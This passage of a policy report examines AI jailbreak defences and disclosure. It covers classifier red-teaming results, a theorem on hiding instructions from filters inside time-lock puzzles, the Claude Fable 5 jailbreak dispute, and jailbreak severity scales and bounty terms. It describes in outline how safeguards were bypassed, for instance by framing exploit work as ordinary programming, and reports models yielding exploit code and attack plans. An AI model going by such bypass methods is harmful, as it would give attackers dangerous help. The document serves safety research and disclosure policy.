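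A low average success rate does not rule out a universal jailbreak, as a public challenge soon showed. In February 2025, Sharma and colleagues invited anyone to try to make a protected version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people took part. The defences held for five days. By the end of the week, four people had got the model to answer all eight questions, and one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

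The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and updated the classifiers in response.

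### The 2026 classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe the successor to Anthropic's earlier classifiers. They first attacked the old design again, and testers found 13 serious flaws in about 695,000 attempts. Four were universal jailbreaks, which took the testers an average of 27 hours each. The old design had a structural weakness because the classifier that checked answers could not see the prompt. An attacker could therefore disguise an answer so that it looked harmless without the question.

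The new system evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It also uses a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity while the model writes its answer. The probe adds almost no computation because the model produces that activity anyway. The probe screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier.

Testers found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak in the final version after about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing required.

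These results are encouraging, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Anthropic says refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third.

The security result rests on testers finding only one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate, they would have found between three and four on average. If such discoveries came at random, testers would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none without any improvement in security. The drop in computation is much larger and is not in doubt.

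Paid testers may also miss jailbreaks that the best attackers can find. Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system, but experts working outside the bounty did. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues do not report a similar success against the final version.

Getting past the classifiers can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack of the kind that had beaten the old classifiers, and to 49% under another. They warn that attackers can probably find techniques that reduce performance less, and the 2026 research on jailbroken models keeping their capabilities suggests that experienced attackers already have.

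Evidence of progress from outside Anthropic is weaker. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that the number of techniques from the company's catalogue that worked on successive Claude models fell from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is too low because the model's suspension interrupted testing, and 0DIN expects it to rise.

### Blocking a whole class from a few examples

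Peng and colleagues studied a different defense, which is to accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and respond quickly when they do. Their method starts with one successful example of a technique. Another AI model writes up to 1,000 variations on it, aimed at different harmful requests, and the developer trains a classifier on these variations and on harmless prompts.

Peng and colleagues tested a classifier against six kinds of jailbreak on three models. After the classifier had learned from one example of each kind, the success rate of those jailbreaks fell by 99.6%. The success rate of altered versions it had never seen fell by 93.6%. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

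Much of the classifier's success came from training on the generated variations. When it trained only on the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when it had the full set of variations. Peng and colleagues also tested a simpler defence that looks for patterns in a prompt's wording. It stopped the original techniques well but did much worse against altered ones, as one would expect of a defence that blocks specific examples rather than the underlying method.

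The benchmark is easier for the defender than real attacks would be, because Peng and colleagues wrote the altered techniques in advance and no attacker was looking for a way around the new classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who knew how the response worked might design techniques to exploit it.

Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the jailbreak. It suits harms that take an attacker many exchanges to cause, because the developer has time to step in. If a single answer can cause great harm, blocking the technique the next day is too late. Peng and colleagues suggest bug bounties and responsible disclosure to help developers learn of new jailbreaks sooner. The value of an outside report depends partly on how fast the developer can act on it.

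### What theory says about filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter can stop every jailbreak. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computing time to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't, so it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

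The theorem about prompt filters makes several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers have proposed ways to build them, but the security of these rests on unproven assumptions about which calculations nobody can speed up.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. If it did not, the developer might as well use the filter as the model.
- The filter cannot see the model's parameters or internal activity while it is in use. Its designers may only send the model prompts beforehand and observe the answers.
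- The filter has to let harmless prompts through, and these are varied enough for a hidden message to blend in.
- The model is one that the authors construct for the purpose, and it finds hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what they contain.

The last assumption is the most important. Ball and colleagues prove that an unfilterable model can exist. They concede that theirs may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, citing a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that cost over $60 million. This is a fair warning, but the theorem does not imply that anyone can hide a puzzle from the classifiers on Claude or GPT-5.6.

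Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check a model's answers, and this one holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies only when harm is difficult to recognise, for example in a complicated business plan that quietly discriminates against some customers. A filter could often easily recognise plain instructions for making a weapon, so the result may not cover them.

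The theorem also doesn't cover some real defences. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system reads the model's internal activity, which Ball and colleagues' prompt filter cannot access. The probe may still be beatable, but its design is consistent with their conclusion that safeguards need access to the model's internals.

Experiments give a more immediate reason for caution than the theorem. Nasr and colleagues got past 12 recently published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, and they got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

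### Can developers fix jailbreaks quickly?

Google, Anthropic and outside researchers disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Google launched a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities that excluded jailbreaks. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that such a programme is not the right format for problems with a model's content. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google's reason is that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reject this, arguing that some methods, such as the one developed by Peng and colleagues, can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic blocked the reported Fable 5 technique in under three weeks, but thinks full robustness is probably impossible.

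Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are discussing a particular reported jailbreak, and the evidence mostly supports them there. A developer with good classifiers can block a known technique, and probably many close variants, within days or weeks. Google's description fits the underlying causes better. Nobody has shown how to make safety training cover everything a model can do, and blocking individual prompts cannot resolve every conflict between helpfulness and safety.

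A company can quickly block one jailbreak technique while its model remains vulnerable to others, as AISI's rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 suggest. This lasting vulnerability is a weak reason to turn reports away, because a quick block still protects people from a technique that attackers may already have, even if somebody finds another one later.

Some jailbreaks will be slow to fix. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows a higher rating when a technique exploits a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to patch. An example might be a technique that relies on the model's skill at following long instructions, which the developer cannot remove without making the product worse. The jailbreaker known as Pliny claims that his withheld technique cannot be fully patched. He may be right that the weakness will remain, but a classifier could still block almost every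 attempt to use it.

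## How is a jailbreak's severity judged, and by whom?

A jailbreak that nobody can fix quickly is urgent only if it lets people do serious harm. In June 2026, AI companies and governments had no agreed way to judge whether a jailbreak did. Users lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days while Anthropic and the US government dealt with one reported technique.

### Pliny's claim about Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Soon afterwards Pliny, the jailbreaker whose claim about an unpatchable technique came up earlier, announced on X that he had "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he claimed to have used several AI agents to get useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said was Fable 5's system prompt.

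Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken Fable 5's safety systems. A true jailbreak, it said, would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In its view, Pliny had only got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly every language model, and the separate classifiers for the most dangerous subjects had kept working. Anthropic said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general, publicly available information. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

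This dispute is partly about the definition of "jailbreak". Safety training is a safeguard, so getting a model past its own refusals is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the answers are harmless. Anthropic's reply used a stricter definition that excludes harmless bypasses. Three weeks later, the company wrote about "minor" jailbreaks that give access to nothing dangerous, a usage closer to the ordinary sense.

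Which model wrote the answers is a factual question. A screenshot from a Fable 5 chat could show an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers blocked requests. Anthropic can check its records to see which model responded, but someone looking at the screenshots has to take Anthropic's word or Pliny's.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

The government acted after a different finding, by researchers at Amazon, which also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the technique was to present a security test as ordinary programming work. Most of the other public detail comes from Anthropic,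 which had an interest in the finding being minor.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, though the directive did not order a general shutdown.

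In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding was wrong, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

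The government's reasoning is harder to reconstruct because its letter didn't explain it. One reasonable worry would have been that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from those abilities. An early bypass could therefore be a warning about the safeguards, even if the first things it revealed were trivial.

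Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with the government and Amazon. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code that exploited one of them. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted it knew few of the specifics.

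Anthropic's case depends on the comparison with weaker models. Anthropic itself classes exploit development as a high-risk cybersecurity task that Fable 5 is supposed to block, so the exploit code looks like more than a harmless response within the safety margin. The company could still call the finding minor because an attacker gained nothing new from it.

Anthropic then trained its new classifier, which blocks the technique almost every time. But blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which, in Anthropic's comparison, had found the same vulnerabilities. So the new classifier may have done little to keep information about these vulnerabilities from an attacker, although it showed that Anthropic could fix a reported weakness.

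The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers approved of safeguards that its directive had treated as inadequate. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

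### Anthropic's draft severity scale

The settlement gave neither side a way to judge the next jailbreak. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it proposed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted users of Mythos. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate ordinary flaws.

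An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, in other words its uplift. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. One that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
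- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, assuming that the attacker already has it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score.

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0, which Anthropic labels "Informational". Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines whether the jailbreak is at level 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

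Anthropic considers an attacker's knowledge of hacking under capability gain and their skill with language models under ease of weaponisation. If a technique produces many supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which are real, it scores lower on capability gain because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. In the case of the exam board's chatbot, capability gain would depend on how much the leaked answers helped a pupil who was already good at maths, while ease of weaponisation would depend on how skilled the pupil had to be with chatbots.

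An assessor may raise the calculated severity level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: the jailbreak produces a single very dangerous output, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software; the weakness will take a long time to patch; or the jailbreak combines with other unfixed findings to make the risk materially worse.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report show no capability gain, and the technique would be at level 0. But the score should depend on what the technique can unlock, and a first report may not show all of that. To be confident in a level 0 score, an assessor would need to try the technique on vulnerabilities that weaker models cannot find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. That is the right claim to test, but outsiders would need the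 details of Anthropic's tests to judge it.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used free logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

If someone in December 2021 had jailbroken an AI model and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been high. If the technique found only this vulnerability, its breadth score would be 0, which would limit the total score. An assessor could then raise the level, because a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software is the sort of output Anthropic had in mind.

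If someone used the same jailbreak to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be zero, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell. The scoring would stop there, even if the technique were all over the internet and worked on the first try. The model would have done the same thing in both cases, but attackers today already have other ways to do it.

A severity rating needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether an old rating of "critical" or "informational" still applies.

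### The Frontier Model Forum's version

As of November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is seeking comments on Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari reports in *Explained*, a Business Standard article, that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks.

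The Forum also uses four scores, each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each as follows:

| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Attack abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
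| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes very heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The Forum's version clearly resembles Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware calls the resemblance striking but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version. The Forum groups capability gain and scope under "severity", and ease of deployment and discovery under "likelihood". Anthropic had already paired the axes the same way, but without those names.

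In the draft, capability gain has a special role only when it is zero. In Version 1.0, according to Tom's Hardware, it acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which could make a large difference. If the scores were simply added, a jailbreak that barely helps attackers but is broad, easy and public would score 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10. A secret one that unlocks everything a model can do but takes great skill to use would score 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 6. Most people would worry more about the second, which is why a ceiling might be useful.

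The Forum also says that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their usual policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings. This warning is useful because developers might otherwise read "zero" or "informational" as permission to ignore a report.

Kumari reports that Microsoft, a founder of the Forum, separately advises judging an incident's severity by its consequences, such as access to private data, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. This works after an attack, but a developer that receives a report before anyone has misused the technique has to estimate the consequences. The four scores are for making that estimate.

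### One technique, scored twice

Suppose a researcher spends months and a lot of computing power finding a jailbreak that works on four companies' models. The jailbreak gets the models to find vulnerabilities and, separately, to write malware. Using it takes some skill. The researcher tells only the four companies. The left-hand column below shows how the jailbreak might score on the Forum's scale. The right-hand column shows how it might score if the researcher had posted the technique online instead.

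| | Withheld | Posted online |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 |
| Simple total out of 12 | 6 | 9 |

The scores are invented, and the Forum's floor and ceiling could change how the totals translate into final ratings. But the technique is the same in both columns, so the scores differ only because of what the researcher did with it. If the post included a ready-made tool, the ease-of-deployment score would rise too.

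The two scales may score a withheld technique differently if it was easy to find. Under Anthropic's draft, discoverability can be 0 because a trusted reporter is keeping the technique confidential. In the Forum's version, as Tom's Hardware describes it, a 0 depends on how much money, access or equipment it takes to find the technique. The Forum's approach seems safer in this case, because someone else could find an easy technique the next day even if the researcher tells no one, and the researcher may not know how easy it was to find.

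Rating a jailbreak as less severe while it is secret makes sense for a developer deciding what to fix first, since a technique on social media needs attention before one that only a single careful researcher knows. But if a confidential report gets a lower rating and therefore a slower fix, an impatient finder has a reason to publish. A developer could avoid this by recording two ratings, one for the jailbreak's current severity and one for its severity if it leaked, and planning the fix around the second. CVSS similarly separates a base score for the flaw itself from an adjustment for whether attack code is in circulation.

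Secrecy may lower the calculated score of a technique like the one Pliny says he has, but under Anthropic's draft, an assessor could still raise its level if it has no quick fix. Suppose the technique in the table exploits an ability that all four companies need their models to have. The companies could not fix it quickly, so their models would still be vulnerable if it later leaked.

Neither scale measures how many companies a jailbreak affects. Breadth and scope count kinds of attack, so the researcher's technique would score the same if it worked on only one company's model. A company rating its own product may not need this information, but a government or coordinator would.

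0DIN, the company whose catalogue of jailbreaks came up earlier, has a rival score that does count them. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula, which in words is:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects it works on + 0.30 × fidelity)

Fidelity measures how much of the forbidden content the answers contain. In 0DIN's example, a technique that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95 out of 10. If it affected only one vendor and two models, it would score about 5.2. The formula measures how widely a technique works, and does that well, but it measures danger poorly because it has no term for uplift or for how easily attackers could obtain the technique. It would therefore work better alongside the other scales than in place of them.

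### Developers grading their own products

Both industry scales come from companies whose own models will be rated on them. A low rating spares a developer embarrassment and makes a slow fix easier to defend. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even FAR.AI, which has many contacts at the developers, has had mixed results reporting problems. The developers listen, but they contest the severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act.

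Developers are well placed to help grade a jailbreak's severity because they can do two things that outside researchers usually cannot. They can run the model without safeguards to see how much the jailbreak unlocks, and they can search their records for accounts that have used the technique. Their involvement becomes a problem when nobody else can check the result.

A published scale helps somewhat even if the developer applies it, because it gives the finder more specific claims to test. A finder who is told that a jailbreak is "minor" cannot easily dispute it. If the developer claims that the jailbreak provides no capability gain, the finder can give the same task to the weaker models the developer named and see whether they succeed. In the Amazon case, anyone with the report could have repeated Anthropic's comparison using Kimi K2.7. This only works if the developer shares its scores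 and comparisons, and it does not help with disagreements about less measurable factors, such as how much skill an attacker needs.

Techzine's wider criticism is that Anthropic is trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry. Anthropic says the draft is an early attempt and that it wants criticism from academia, civil society, government and other companies. It concedes that any scoring method will be imperfect, and says that industry rules should eventually become law and apply equally to all leading developers. In the meantime, it has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to let officials test the new safeguards it builds in response. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, including a new HackerOne programme. These promises are useful, but they don't give a finder anyone to appeal to when Anthropic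 rates a report too low.

The government could be that second judge, but its actions in June weigh against the idea. Officials restricted a model without explaining their criteria, and several weaker models could match the finding they relied on. A government assessor would have to publish its reasoning to improve much on a developer's own verdict. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* reports that the White House has since completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of leading models before release. The White House had not confirmed that any company had agreed to take part, and testing what a model can do before release does not settle how serious a later jailbreak is.

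### When other models improve

Comparing a jailbreak with the tools already available prevents false alarms. If a free model will find a vulnerability for anyone who asks, a jailbreak that makes Fable 5 find the same vulnerability gives attackers nothing new. Shutting down one model over something that many others do would be wasteful.

Under this approach, every time a company releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of all its competitors' models are rated less severe. The total danger may have grown, but each company can correctly say that its own model adds little. Rating jailbreaks individually cannot reveal this, so someone would also have to track what attackers can do with all the available models combined.

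Cross-model jailbreaks make the problem worse. In the earlier example, a researcher's technique works on four companies' models. Each company could say that an attacker who lost access to its model would get the same help by jailbreaking one of the other three, so the capability gain on its own model is zero. All four could then rate the technique as informational, even though it gives attackers something nobody had before. It makes more sense to compare against what attackers could do if the technique did not exist. Anthropic says that existing tools include weaker AI models, and Tom's Hardware gives language models with fewer safeguards as an example of the alternatives that count under the Forum's version. An explicit rule that assessors must ignore other models unlocked by the same technique would prevent companies from using one another's models to justify a low rating.

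A jailbreak's severity rating can also rise if the technique still works on a much more capable successor model, because it then gives access to more capabilities. Although a particular output can lose its value, as Log4Shell shows, a technique for getting outputs may gain value with each release. Developers would therefore need to re-rate unpatched techniques whenever they launch a new model.

### Harms outside cybersecurity

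Anthropic's scale and the Forum's both cover only cyber jailbreaks, and neither would transfer easily to CBRN weapons. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores highest on capability gain when it helps experts and lower when it helps only novices. With chemical and biological weapons, the main worry is about non-experts, so a jailbreak that gave a specialist no new help could still be very dangerous.

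Growing public availability of the same information is less reassuring for poisons than for software flaws. A software flaw becomes much less useful to attackers once scanners detect it and users install the fix. People have no equivalent protection against most poisons, so a recipe for one can remain dangerous long after it becomes easier to find.

The closest thing to a CBRN rubric for jailbreaks is an extension of 0DIN's score. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes modules for chemical and biological threats and genetic manipulation, as well as illicit drugs and copyright violations. Each module scores an answer from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content it contains. These scores make results comparable, but they do not measure how much the answer adds to what an attacker could already learn elsewhere. The overall formula also has no term for how harmful a subject is, so a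 jailbreak about chemical weapons rates the same as one about copyrighted text when the other numbers are equal.

The Frontier Model Forum has published papers on biosafety thresholds for leading models and on reporting tiers for biological safety evaluations. These thresholds and tiers could be a starting point for judging a jailbreak's severity, but they are not ratings for jailbreaks.

A test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for the US Congress, produced attack plans that neither industry scale covers, because none was for a cyberattack. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, investigators tried to get the plans from four leading chatbots, in versions available in spring 2026. All four refused at first, but after the investigators used well-known kinds of jailbreak, each produced a plan in under 12 hours. Two plans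 were for mass-casualty bombings and two were for attacks on the electrical grid using physical weapons. The GAO judged the plans viable and withheld its prompts.

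## Where can a finder report a jailbreak, and on what terms?

In late 2026, the options for reporting a jailbreak depend mostly on its subject and the company that made the model. Someone who finds a cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 can report it without signing anything and publish it later. Someone who gets Claude to reveal how to make a biological weapon can earn up to $35,000, but must promise to keep the jailbreak secret. Someone who jailbreaks Gemini or Grok can report it through a feedback button or a general email address.

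### The developers' channels

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for biological jailbreaks and require finders to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep certain information secret. Their other reporting channels have looser terms or none.

| Channel | What it takes | Who can use it | Payment | Can the finder tell other developers? | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, bio bounty | Universal biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants, under an NDA | $50,000 | Not clearly | Only with consent |
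| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants, under an NDA | Up to $35,000 | Not clearly | Only with consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, public form | Universal biological jailbreaks | Anyone | None offered | No terms stated | No terms stated |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA | None | Yes | Yes, once the timing is agreed |
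| Anthropic, email | Any jailbreak or safety problem | Anyone | None offered | Apparently yes | Apparently yes, once Anthropic confirms |
| Google | Complaints about single answers | Any user | None offered | No terms stated | No terms stated |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), email | Problems with model behaviour | Anyone | None offered | No terms stated | No terms stated |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded | – | – | – | – |

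The rows for Google, SpaceXAI and Meta are based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who compared the companies' channels in August 2026. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. The other three companies' programmes, where they exist, cover ordinary security problems such as stolen company data or access to other people's accounts.

OpenAI's bio bounty used to run in short rounds. The spring 2026 round accepted only jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex Desktop app. In July, OpenAI made the programme permanent, with GPT-5.6 as the model to attack, and began accepting applications at any time. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, which may put off people who work under a pseudonym.

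Other jailbreaks of OpenAI's models are harder to report. The public bounty for safety problems that OpenAI (2026) launched in March excludes jailbreaks. It covers problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI may also reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to harm and has a discrete fix. A universal jailbreak could easily meet the first condition and fail the second, since a developer can often block a technique without removing the weakness behind it. Someone with a chemical or cyber jailbreak therefore depends on an exception or on one of the private campaigns that OpenAI occasionally runs on particular harms.

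Google relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark an answer with a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. Users can report unlawful content through a separate form, where Google warns that it may not act on complaints. Neither tool has a place to describe the method, so Google might learn that Gemini gave a bad answer without learning how the same jailbreak could produce many more.

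### Anthropic's two programmes

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) runs through HackerOne, a platform for bug bounties. Participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with its current classifiers. They can submit a jailbreak at any time. Anthropic grades the model's answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale for jailbreaks that are both new and universal.

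Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They may not reveal any jailbreak without permission, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. The ban also covers the test questions, details of the classifiers and the names of other participants. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely.

The questions in this bounty cover only biological threats, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as a CBRN bounty. A technique that worked only for chemical weapons, the subject of Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025, might therefore not qualify.

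The cyber programme has almost the opposite terms. After the trouble over Fable 5, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of that model, also through HackerOne. The programme doesn't pay, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains the difference. The government had just forced Fable 5 offline over a cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic badly needed to show that it handled such reports well. The timing supports their explanation, but it is also reasonable to be stricter about biology, because instructions for making a biological weapon stay dangerous much longer than a software flaw. That justifies keeping the model's answers secret for a long time, but it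 doesn't explain why a participant should need permission to warn OpenAI.

### Reporting a biological jailbreak without an NDA

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that a researcher who is not accepted onto a bounty, or will not sign the NDA, has nowhere to safely disclose a CBRN jailbreak to developers. Taken literally, this overlooks Anthropic's help centre page *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), which links to a form where anyone can submit a universal jailbreak that elicits information about biological threats. The page mentions no application or NDA.

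Anthropic offers no payment for jailbreaks reported through its form and sets no deadline for a reply. It also does not say whether finders may publish or whether it might sue them. The page dates from March 2026, so anyone planning to use the form months later would need to check that Anthropic still accepts reports through it.

Anthropic also accepts jailbreaks by email. In the May 2026 version of its ordinary bug bounty policy, Anthropic rules jailbreaks out of scope but asks finders to email a dedicated address with enough detail to reproduce the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, makes the same request but gives a different address. A finder who is unsure which to use could reasonably write to both.

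So an outsider does have somewhere to report a biological jailbreak of Claude. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint is more convincing if "safely" means under known terms. They say they have had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for a finding, which most researchers cannot do.

The order in which a finder uses these channels could matter a lot. Suppose a researcher has a biological jailbreak that works on both Claude and GPT-5.6. If she joins Anthropic's bounty and submits it there first, the NDA may prevent her from telling OpenAI. If she emails both companies first, both are warned, and she can still apply to a bounty afterwards. She would need to ask whether the earlier report affects the reward, because Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks.

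### The arguments over secrecy

The first argument for secrecy agreements is that, without one, a participant could post a working technique on social media the day after submitting it, and attackers could use it while the developer was still training a new classifier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can design explosives and plan attacks.

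It can be worth keeping a jailbreak secret even after it is fixed, because variations may still work and the original may work on other models. The test questions and the details of the classifiers would also help an attacker, even if that jailbreak no longer worked, so a company that gives them to outsiders has good reason to want a contract.

These arguments are about the method, the answers and the test materials, and give little support for hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the company took to fix it. The current NDAs also bar participants from revealing those facts, so the public and policymakers cannot tell how often the safeguards fail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety. They have an interest here, because Barton-Cooper has dealt with these agreements as a finder.

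Keeping a jailbreak secret from other developers is harder to defend. Neither company's NDA clearly allows a participant to tell anyone else about a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models. The more companies a technique affects, the more people could be harmed while only one company knows about it. Participants also cannot freely warn a government or show the technique to independent experts.

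A participant whose submission is rejected has little recourse. The company grades the report on a rubric the participant hasn't seen, it can decline to pay, and the NDA still applies. Users of the forum Hacker News raised this objection when OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, and one who was interested in the subject wrote that signing an NDA was a lot to ask. A few forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled people stay away, but losing even one could be a serious loss for a company, since few experts can beat the best classifiers.

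The software industry is having a similar argument over NDAs. Legal scholars have documented them spreading through bug bounties and weakening the older custom of publishing after a limited embargo. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but narrow what they cover. A company could keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but the finder could describe the work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Finders could also notify governments and other affected developers. This addresses most of the reasons for secrecy. It is still hard to decide how general a description has to be, because a skilled attacker can sometimes rebuild a technique from a short summary.

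### When nobody answers

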